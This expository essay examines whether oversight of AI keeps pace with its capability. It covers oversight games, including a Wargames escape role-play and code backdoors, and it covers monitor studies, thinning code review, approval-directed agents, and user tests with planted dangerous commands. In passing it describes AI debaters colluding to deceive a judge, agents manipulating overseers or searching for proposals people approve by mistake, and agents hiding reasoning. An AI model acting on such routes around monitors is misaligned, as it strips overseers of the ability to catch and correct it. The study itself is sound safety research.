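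Once a Guard has reached the upper plateau, replacing it with a more capable one does not improve oversight, however much smarter the system it watches becomes.

### The four oversight games

In the party game *Mafia*, five villagers, who play the part of the Guard, try to identify the player who is secretly the Mafia before the Mafia eliminates too many of them. Both sides' performance rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster.

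*Debate* is another proposed method of scalable oversight. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and decides which answer is right. A weak judge may be unable to check a persuasive claim alone, but can perhaps understand an opponent who points out a contradiction in it. In this version, the debaters argued over three rounds, and the judge could not see the source article that the question was based on.

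In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. On three of the four sets of questions, judges' scores rose with general ability while debaters' scores stayed flat. On the fourth set, both were mostly flat. Flat scores for debaters are expected, since a better debater also faces a better opponent. But debate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

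In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the Guard judges whether the program contains one. Guards started with an advantage, but general ability helped Houdini more. More capable models produced more faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. Much of Houdini's gain therefore came from ordinary programming skill, and that part should stop growing once every model can program well enough.

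*Wargames* simulates five months at a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays the monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded. Models with greater general ability were better monitors but hardly better at escaping. The researchers caution that role-playing an escape is quite different from escaping.

The overseer gained more than its opponent from extra ability in three of the four games. This is the study's most encouraging result, and it lets us define "keeping pace" fairly exactly. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to the overseer's skill at the game and half a point to its opponent's, and the two start evenly matched. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%. But if the opponent gains 300 points while the overseer gains 100, the chance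 falls to 43%. The overseer therefore keeps up as long as it improves at least half as fast as the system it oversees.

### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also use the scores to study what they call nested scalable oversight, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the overseer of a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

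In an invented game, the overseer has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point to either side. The target system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. If that overseer oversees the target directly, it is 100 points behind in the game (400 minus 300) and wins 36% of the time. The alternative is to split the 400-point gap into smaller steps.

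| Number of steps | Size of each step | Overseer's position in the game | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 100 behind | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 points | 100 ahead | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 points | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 50 points | 250 ahead | 81% | 18% |

A second step helps because it replaces one unfavourable game with two favourable ones. Adding more steps makes each one only a little safer and gives the chain more places to fail. With eight steps, the chain does half as well as a single attempt, even though each step looks safe on its own.

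If the overseer had no advantage, splitting the distance into steps would only lower the chance of success. One step of 400 points would succeed 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points would succeed 6%. The researchers prove that this holds in general for games where ability helps both sides equally. They also show that the best number of steps grows with the distance when the overseer has a very large advantage.

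So adding steps can't make up for a game that is too hard for the overseer. For the two-step chain in the example to reach 95%, the overseer's advantage would have to be about 840 points instead of 300.

### Success at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to their four games, with the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. For a target system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimate these chances of success:

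| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | System under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the target gets stronger. The estimate of 51.7% for debate is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's far higher rate doesn't show that oversight works better there.

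These projections extend fairly far beyond the data. The researchers tested 14 models between February and April 2025, with Chatbot Arena scores from 1103 to 1377. That range is 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The projections assume that the straight lines continue and that nobody reaches the upper plateau. The tested models are also far behind today's, and they tried to defeat oversight only because a prompt told them to.

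The idea of a chain also depends on the assumption that winning one of these games provides a trustworthy overseer for the next step, which seems to me at least as doubtful as the straight lines. Winning means detecting or stopping a model that is working against you. Somebody would still have to repair that model and confirm that the repair had worked before it could be trusted as an overseer.

Even so, the framework accounts for how often oversight has to succeed, which a single success rate leaves out. If each handover to a new generation of models has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still having control falls below half at the seventh handover. That takes seven years if a new generation arrives every year, but only 21 months if one arrives every three months. Faster progress can therefore shorten the period of control even if each handover is as safe as before.

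### Weaker teachers and weaker monitors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, an approach called weak-to-strong training. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought the trained model close to GPT-3.5's performance, well above the weaker model's but still below GPT-4's full ability. The trained model had evidently learned what the task was without copying all of the weaker model's mistakes.

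Researchers later analysed the effect mathematically and tested it with image models. Goel and colleagues' experiment with small supervisors and larger students is also part of this work. Weak-to-strong training has always been limited as evidence about control, because the weak teacher makes honest mistakes and the student has no aim of its own to hide. Researchers tried to add an opponent with the oversight games.

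METR has tested oversight against an opponent in a setting closer to ordinary work. In one experiment, an agent carried out a software task while pursuing a second task, and another model reviewed its actions and tried to detect the second task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, as it does in the games. METR also measured how much it helps the monitor to see the agent's written reasoning. That help may not last, since OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability.

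METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out the larger aim of finding scaling laws for automated monitors. Such laws would predict how well a monitor detects an agent's misbehaviour, given the strength of each. They would be more useful than scaling laws for party games because companies already use monitors.

### What happened to review when output tripled

Software companies keep records of who reviewed what, which makes it possible to measure how human oversight changes as AI output grows. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, and colleagues can examine the change before anyone merges it. This review is one of the closest everyday equivalents of advance approval.

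*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that put no limit on its programmers' use of commercial AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. This matters because the most enthusiastic users were already more productive before they had the tools.

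The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the researchers' cautious estimate is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold rise. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

Review grew much more slowly. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

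People reviewed many more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. If the shares and the volume start from the same period, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the beginning. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Much of the extra human review was also thin. Pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% of the total to about 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at around 50%. The median reviewer left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number approved in silence. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading, of course.)

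None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The company merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

I think this evidence is too weak to show that oversight kept pace as AI reviewers took over work that people no longer had time for. The share of changes that pass review is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and counting fixes misses faults that nobody has noticed. The researchers claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence also comes from a single company, though an informative one, since it had more reason than most to make the arrangement work.

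Open-source software shows a similar pattern. In popular projects, 61% of pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without recording a review. Reviewers who do engage with AI code seem to scrutinize it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

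### Attention per line of code

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed stayed at around 80% where the researchers detected no AI use, and was usually lower where they did. That gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submitted hundreds in a quarter.

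Comment counts are more informative than the review rate. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the others. Since the amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell to a little under half, the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it is consistent with the three commented reviews a month by the company's reviewers. People's attention seems to have stayed about constant while the amount of code grew.

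Here a reviewer may easily understand each change, but there are too many to review. In the oversight games, by contrast, the overseer fails because it is less capable. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They propose testing understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it at short notice, like examiners at a thesis defence. Those people must explain, without help from AI, how it works and why they made it that way. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, since nobody can. If they fail, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled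 the gap in their understanding.

Auditors would only need to check a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they would need 90 audits for the same chance. No frontier laboratory has tried the scheme, so nobody knows the failure rate.

In the same paper, Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This fits with Leike's account of Anthropic's slow progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. However, laboratories keep much of their training private, so some may use these protocols without documenting it publicly. The claim also concerns protocols such as debate, which researchers have tested in limited settings. Laboratories do use simpler kinds of AI oversight, including automatic code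 review and monitors that watch agents at work.

### Why oversight has no time horizon

None of these measurements can be put on the same scale as METR's time horizons. The oversight games estimate the chance of winning at a given difference in Elo scores. Studies of monitors report detection rates, and studies of code review count comments and approvals. A company could improve on one measure while getting worse on another, as the software company did when AI review expanded and people left written comments less often.

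Bodkin and colleagues describe two more direct measures of oversight, both proposed by Chan and colleagues. One is to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether a laboratory's actual oversight would catch it. The other is to look back at serious defects and record how long each took to discover and how much review it had received. If laboratories published these results for each generation of models, outsiders could at least see whether oversight was getting better or worse.

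A more direct counterpart to the time horizon would be the length, in human working time, of the longest task whose result an overseer can judge correctly nine times out of ten. If the models' horizon doubled every four months and this one doubled every eight, oversight would be falling behind. But researchers would need to know the right answers to score the overseer's judgements, which would push them towards tasks with clear criteria. A good score on those would be weak evidence of how well the overseer can judge tasks with fuzzy criteria.

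## How would an agent that needs approval for its plans work?

An AI agent that needs approval for its plans can work in one of two ways. It can show its plan to an overseer and wait for an answer. Or it can predict how highly the overseer would rate each available action after thinking carefully about it, then take the action with the highest predicted rating, usually without asking anyone. The first design takes more of the overseer's time, but it lets them reject a plan before the agent acts. The second usually gives them no such chance, because the agent relies on its own prediction of what they would reject.

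### Showing the plan and waiting

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Either could have a preview function, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. The AI would describe its planned actions before taking them, so that people could call them off. Some coding agents now do something similar when they show a plan before editing any files.

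Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a kind of genie that takes orders of limited scope, such as painting one car pink, and can ask its user questions before and during the work. In a discussion under the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches how it might work. People set a short-term objective, and the AI describes a plan and its likely consequences. People check the description, the AI carries out the plan, and people review the results before making another request. Throughout, the AI tries to keep side effects small and reports any large ones it expects.

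Yudkowsky thinks such a system is probably much easier to build than a sovereign, because people do the long-range thinking. A genie might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the effect of AI burrito-making on society.

How much a preview helps depends on how well the AI understands its users. A plan with large consequences has too many details to show, so the AI has to summarise, and one question in the reading-group notes is how it would know which details to include. If it misunderstands people's values and can't tell where, it has no reason to mention the detail that would alarm them. The preview works best when the AI can tell that some feature of the plan might matter to people but not whether they would object. The worry about omitted details is strongest for plans that would reshape the world, and weaker for something like a 40-line code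 change, which a person can read in full before approving.

Waiting for people also slows the AI down. According to the same notes, a daily check-in would slow it only a little, even if it did an enormous amount between check-ins, but it would almost halt if a person had to understand every decision about its internal resources. Overseen systems might then lose out to more autonomous ones, especially if the oversight mostly guards against unlikely disasters.

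An AI might also try to manipulate the person who gives it instructions. Yudkowsky observes in *User manipulation* that an AI built to follow instructions will, by default, predict more success if those instructions are easier, so it has a reason to influence whoever writes them.

Approval can also come before each action during training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a scheme in which a human supervisor scores a proposed action, the agent then takes it, and training teaches the agent to propose actions that score well. If the score came after the action, the agent could get a high score by corrupting the scoring, for example by altering the record the supervisor sees. An action can't change a score that was fixed before it was taken. The paper calls this scheme impractical and uses it mainly to explain a method that does not keep a person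 in the loop.

### Predicting the rating

Christiano set out the predicting design in 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In symbols, the agent follows the rule

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a) | K].

Here a is any action the agent could take, and R(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give that action after long thought. K is everything the agent knows. E is the expected value, the average of the possible ratings weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The agent takes a*, the action that argmax picks because it has the highest expected rating.

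Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives a refund request a week after the deadline. It estimates a 70% chance that the manager would rate a refund 0.9 and a 30% chance of a 0.2 rating, which gives an expected rating of 0.69. It expects ratings of 0.4 for refusing and 0.75 for asking the manager, so it asks. If it knew the manager better and put the expected rating of a refund at 0.85, it would refund the customer, and the manager might never hear about it.

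The formula does not specify how the overseer should arrive at a rating. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, supplies a model in which the rating is the overseer's own estimate of how well things will turn out:

r = E[U(H) | e, a, o].

H is the whole history of the world, and U(H) is how good that history is by the system designer's standards. The overseer estimates U(H) from the agent's action a, from whatever it observes of the world, o, and from any extra information e that only the overseer has.

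It matters whether the overseer judges by the action or by its results. Oesterheld shows this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents, so taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000.

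The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees the money and rates the agent by it. If the overseer never sees the money and has to rate the agent's choice instead, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. Few real decisions look like this puzzle, but the result suggests why Christiano, as Oesterheld reads him, thinks it crucial that the overseer looks only at the action. The agent's behaviour then reflects how the overseer weighs options.

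### A design without a fixed goal

Christiano first argues that the design commits people to very little. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and its builders could lock in subtler faults, such as bad starting assumptions or a strange attitude to infinite payoffs. When an approval-directed agent meets an unforeseen situation, it does what its overseer would most approve of, so nobody has to decide beforehand what it should do. It can even change its own reasoning process or its overseer if the current overseer would approve.

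He also expects its failures to be mild. If an apathetic overseer looks at proposed actions only superficially, the agent will do sloppy work, and people will soon notice unless the overseer has deliberately approved of hiding it. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. And if an approval-directed agent turns out smarter than expected, it merely can't use all of its intelligence.

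Mild failure is plausible when carelessness makes the ratings vague, but less so when the overseer makes the same mistake every time. For example, a manager who never thinks about security will rate insecure software as highly as secure software. The agent can then produce programs that are fast, attractive and easy to break into, with no visible sign of poor work. The harm could be severe even though the agent isn't working against the manager.

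Christiano's third argument is that the agent and its overseer can become more capable together. Specifying a goal for a very powerful AI may require, at least in principle, an overseer who can evaluate the entire future of the universe. Approval-direction could instead begin with a simple agent and an overseer who judges simple actions. In Hubinger's version for trained models, called approval-based amplification, a model learns to maximise the approval of an overseer who has the model's help, so each improvement in the model also strengthens the overseer. The method also penalises behaviour that the strengthened overseer thinks is likely to be catastrophic.

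This works only if each overseer approves of moving to a stronger one and can recognise a real improvement. The oversight games of Engels and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since every handover is another chance to fail. Being able to change overseers prevents lock-in, but it also makes mistakes more serious, because an overseer who approves a bad successor gives up control over all later ratings.

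### The weaker party sets the limit

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano concedes that the less able of the two therefore limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, for example, the agent makes the moves its overseer would consider good, although Christiano wants one that makes moves that are good.

An agent and its overseer can agree on no more good plans than the weaker of them can recognise, and they may agree on fewer. Suppose 100 possible plans would help a company, and the agent recognises 90 of them while the overseer recognises 60. They can agree on 60 at most. If each misses plans independently of the other, they will agree on about 54.

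Christiano suggests several ways to loosen the limit. Since the rating is hypothetical, the overseer can be imagined thinking about each decision for far longer than any real person could, and doing so for many agents at once, without the actual person having to do any of this work. The hypothetical overseer can also have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

The overseer could also rate smaller decisions. An ordinary chess player can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is right, but may have sensible opinions about which lines to examine first and where to look deeper. A program that made billions of these choices each second, each as the player would want after careful thought, could play far better than the player. The overseer can become more capable over time, too. The agent might advise on how to define a better overseer, help the present one with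 its ratings, or oversee a more powerful successor.

Most of these remedies shift work to the agent. To predict what a committee with powerful computers would conclude after a year of study, the agent has to do much of the committee's thinking. That may be acceptable, since it is the agent's ability that keeps rising, but the committee never meets, so nobody can check the prediction.

Long reflection may also change the person who reflects. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or conclude that they were living in a simulation. He therefore prefers to ask what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. People could occasionally run that test and compare the answers with the agent's predictions. However, a few hours of thought raise the limit by much less than a year would.

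### The bridge that might collapse

If an overseer knows more than the agent and uses the rating scale badly, the agent can become reckless. In Christiano's example, the agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, and waiting is best if it isn't. With a 99% chance that the bridge is sound, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so the agent drives across. It would do the same even if a collapse would kill a busload of people, because the ratings show only which action is best, not how much worse the other one is.

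One remedy is to rate the agent on what it knew. With a 1% risk of disaster, the sensible choice was to wait, so waiting earns a rating of 1 even if the bridge was safe. Crossing earns a high rating only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe.

The other remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose the overseer rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent waits. It would cross if the chance of collapse were below 0.5%. By choosing 0.995, the overseer in effect treats driving into a collapse instead of waiting as 199 times as bad as waiting at a sound bridge instead of crossing.

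Christiano recommends both remedies, which are easier to apply if the overseer understands what possibilities the agent is considering and why. The problem arises only because the overseer knows more than the agent. An overseer who, like the agent, knew only the 1% figure would rate waiting as the best action. So the extra resources and hindsight that loosen the weaker party's limit also make this mistake possible.

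At the bridge, the agent can do better by asking the overseer whether it is sound. Suppose asking lowers the rating for the right choice by 0.001. In the 99% of cases where the overseer says the bridge is sound, the agent crosses and gets 0.999. In the rest it waits and gets 0.994. The expected rating for asking is 0.99895, which is higher than for crossing or waiting without asking. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult the real person even if it has already predicted the answer correctly. An agent with that habit will also ask when it is confident but wrong.

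### Does the real person add any safety?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this under Arbital's entry on task-based AI. Christiano proposed modifying any genie that behaves safely with a person involved so that, whenever it would have consulted the person, it does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's response and acts as if the person had given it. He called this a pseudo-genie and claimed that it could fail catastrophically only if it predicted inaccurately or the original genie would have failed too.

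He wanted the change because the amount of human involvement required grows quickly. People might need advice from AI assistants to make a decision, and those assistants might need human decisions to give it. If every decision requires advice from three assistants, and every piece of advice requires another such decision, there are 243 decisions at the fifth level down.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the claim, with conditions. One was that the person must behave the same even though the pseudo-genie answered the 99 earlier questions by prediction instead of asking. But he didn't expect the genies that should be built to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels whose contents only the person can see. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, although it holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable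 given the evidence, but to the person it is obviously wrong. Yudkowsky considered such cases the reason for keeping people involved.

He also worried about small errors that add up to a disaster. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of objecting in any given round of instructions. Predicting no objection is right 99% of the time. But over 100 independent rounds, the person has a 63% chance of objecting at least once, while a system that always predicts the most likely response never objects. An agent that drew its predictions at random, in proportion to their probability, would sometimes object, but in the wrong rounds.

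Christiano replied that mispredicting people rarely leads to catastrophe. He argued that a sophisticated predictor would not predict that its user will issue instructions that foreseeably get the user killed, and that getting this right doesn't require a subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had not shown that every deadly action would involve a mistaken prediction. The agent might correctly predict that a person would approve a proposal, and the proposal might still kill them, because some part of the system had searched for extreme proposals that people approve by mistake.

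Yudkowsky's objection seems harder to answer. A better predictor makes fewer errors about what people will say, but it doesn't stop people from approving the wrong thing. Asking a real person doesn't fix that either, since that person would also have said yes. Asking does protect against cases like the barrels, where earlier answers are a poor guide to the next one.

### Goals inside the predictor

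Predicting the overseer accurately takes work, and the agent might choose its calculations because they help it predict. Choosing them for that reason is already reasoning towards a goal, so an agent that looks approval-directed from outside could be goal-directed in its internal reasoning.

Christiano would apply the same rule to the agent's thinking, so that it performs a calculation because the overseer would rate that step highly. The rule can't govern every calculation, since working out whether the overseer would approve takes further calculations, each of which would also need approval. He points out that goal-directed programs don't use their goals to choose every step either. A computer moves data from one register to another simply because the next instruction requires it. At its lowest level, an approval-directed agent could likewise follow simple rules that someone chose because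 they tend to produce actions the overseer approves of.

He gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also indicate when more examples were needed. No part of that component would pursue a goal of its own.

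Larger components are harder to make approval-directed. The 2014 essay expresses doubt that builders could get approval-directed agents by searching through many candidates and keeping those that behaved well in tests. Such a search gives builders little control over how a candidate works inside. An agent that maximised reported approval in the tests also might not do so elsewhere, much as evolution selected people for reproduction but people don't reliably maximise it.

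Christiano later changed his mind and thought such methods probably could work. The question has since become more pressing because developers train the leading models largely by adjusting them until their outputs score well. Christiano considered the possibility of hidden goals his most important open question, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

### Learning approval from examples

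The agent also has to find out what its overseer approves of. In the easiest case Christiano considered, the agent has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Its builders could then ask in words how the overseer would rate an action from 0 to 1, given an understanding of the situation and a few hours to think. To upgrade the overseer, the builders would only have to describe a different one. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014, but today's language models will answer a question of that form about almost any action that someone can describe, though not necessarily accurately.

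In the harder case, the agent learns from ratings alone. It keeps a record of what it has observed, and the overseer may enter a rating for any action at any past moment. At each step, the agent predicts what rating the overseer would enter for each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. A clever agent will eventually work out that "approval" just means whatever rating the overseer enters later. Christiano argued that it still wouldn't try to manipulate the ratings, because it only predicts them and doesn't plan how to bring about high ones.

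He was less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it where much was at stake. Someone else might get access to the record and enter ratings, or the agent might become convinced that it was in a simulation run by someone who would enter ratings to steer it.

There is also much less evidence about which actions a particular person would approve of than about cause and effect. Christiano thought a fairly weak learner could still pick up useful generalisations, for example that overseers tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. He expected an agent that misunderstands something simple to do little rather than do harm. For deeper misunderstandings, he relied on the overseer having taught the agent that it is good to consult them, but an agent at the tenth barrel has no sign that it should ask.

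### Approved actions and approved reasons

Overseers sometimes rate a bad action highly because they don't understand it. An agent that maximises the ratings will find and take these actions, like the party planner whose plans only look excellent. Christiano thought an agent whose internal steps also needed approval would not exploit such errors.

Suppose an agent writes financial reports. Its overseer would rate a careful report 0.8, but is overly impressed by charts and would rate a report full of attractive, misleading charts 0.95. An agent that maximises the rating of the finished report would choose the misleading charts. Now suppose the agent instead chooses each step by the approval it predicts the overseer would give that step. "Check the figures against the accounts" might rate 0.9, while "Find out what makes the overseer give high ratings to inaccurate reports" might rate 0.05,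 because the overseer can see what is wrong with that step even if its result would fool them. The agent never carries out the search, so it doesn't discover that charts impress the overseer too much.

This is the most attractive idea in the proposal, and it partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, which depends on part of the system looking for proposals that people approve by mistake. But overseers can misjudge a step of reasoning as well as a report. "Compare this draft with earlier reports that did well" sounds harmless but could still lead to the charts. For the idea to work, overseers must judge steps better than they judge results, and the steps they see must be the ones that produce the decision. In a neural network, most of the steps are arithmetic that nobody can read. Training on approval might also teach an agent to conceal its reasons, which is part of the larger problem of deception.

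### Good plans that nobody understands

A strict overseer can refuse to approve anything whose purpose isn't clear. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents with an overseer's foresight, discusses a version in which the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. It rates this among the safest and most restrictive options, since the agent can't begin a strategy that the overseer wouldn't know how to continue.

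The loss can be large even if the overseer decides sensibly. Suppose an overseer can't understand ten plans. Nine would each gain the company $1 million, and the tenth would lose it $20 million. They look alike to the overseer, who has to accept or reject them all. Accepting all ten would lose $11 million, so the overseer should reject them, but the company then gives up the $9 million it would have gained from the good ones. A competitor with a less cautious overseer would make money until it came to the bad plan.

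Breaking a plan into small steps recovers some of the loss, as in Christiano's chess program, because people can often judge a step when they can't judge the whole. He notes that a system built from approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for its overseer to understand, and he counts this as an advantage. It does help capability, and such agents probably need it to compete, but it complicates advance approval. If the overseer has approved every part but can't assess the combination, the safety of the whole depends on whether steps that each deserve approval add up to a result that deserves it too. Christiano claims they do if the overseer's judgements are coherent, but few people's judgements are coherent over thousands of small decisions.

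### After the plan is approved

An overseer approves a plan before the agent acts, but events may not match the plan's assumptions. If a plan has 50 steps and each independently has a 2% chance of going differently from what the plan assumed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The agent could list its response to every contingency in advance, but ten steps with three possible outcomes each produce 59,049 paths.

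Suppose an overseer approves a plan to move a customer database to new servers on Saturday night. Halfway through, the new disk fills up, and the agent can make room by deleting old logs. The plan doesn't mention logs. Deleting them might be a trivial detail of the approved move, or it might destroy the only record of a fraud. Somebody has to decide which departures from a plan need fresh approval, and the agent has to recognise one when it occurs. Arbital's entry on task-based AI says that questions asked during the work also help only if the agent identifies the situation as ambiguous.

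*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring agents to pause for a human decision at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the next action is. Developers could relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable. In the database example, it would make sense for the agent to pause before deleting anything that has no backup.

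Pausing has consequences too. If the agent stops halfway through moving a database, the database may be unusable, and if the overseer is away until Monday, customers may lose more from the pause than from losing the logs. To work, an approval therefore has to cover what the agent should do while it waits, such as restoring the old servers, and how long that option will remain open.

An approval-directed agent chooses each action by estimating how its overseer would rate the options, so a gap in a plan doesn't affect it in the same way. When the disk fills up, it compares the ratings it expects for deleting the logs, restoring the old servers or telephoning someone. But it has the fewest past ratings to learn from in surprising situations, so its predictions are least reliable just when it has no approved plan to follow. Its designers can compensate by having overseers give high ratings to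 asking what to do in unfamiliar situations, but then someone must again be available to answer.

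## Do people catch bad plans and actions before they approve them?

Most of the evidence about advance approval comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer and often need the user's approval first. They mainly ask for it either by prompting the user to allow or deny each action, such as running a command, or by showing a plan for the whole task before starting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company added plan review, called Plan Mode, to its coding agent, Claude Code, because a task can take dozens of actions and users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. In Plan Mode, the user can edit the plan before approving it and can still interrupt the work later.

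Prompts usually give the reviewer less information than plans do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the file contains.

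### What users approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 99% of prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex.

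Many users avoid at least some permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

Smaller studies find the same habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In an ordinary interface, that click lets the agent use a tool without restriction from then on. The researchers tested an alternative that limits each standing permission to a specific scope, so a careless click permits less.

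*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports involve both). According to the paper, users accept the risk of turning off the prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

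### The planted command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous action, somebody has to show them one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an artificial environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.)

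The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier that separates risky actions from safe ones, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester blocked.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
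| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

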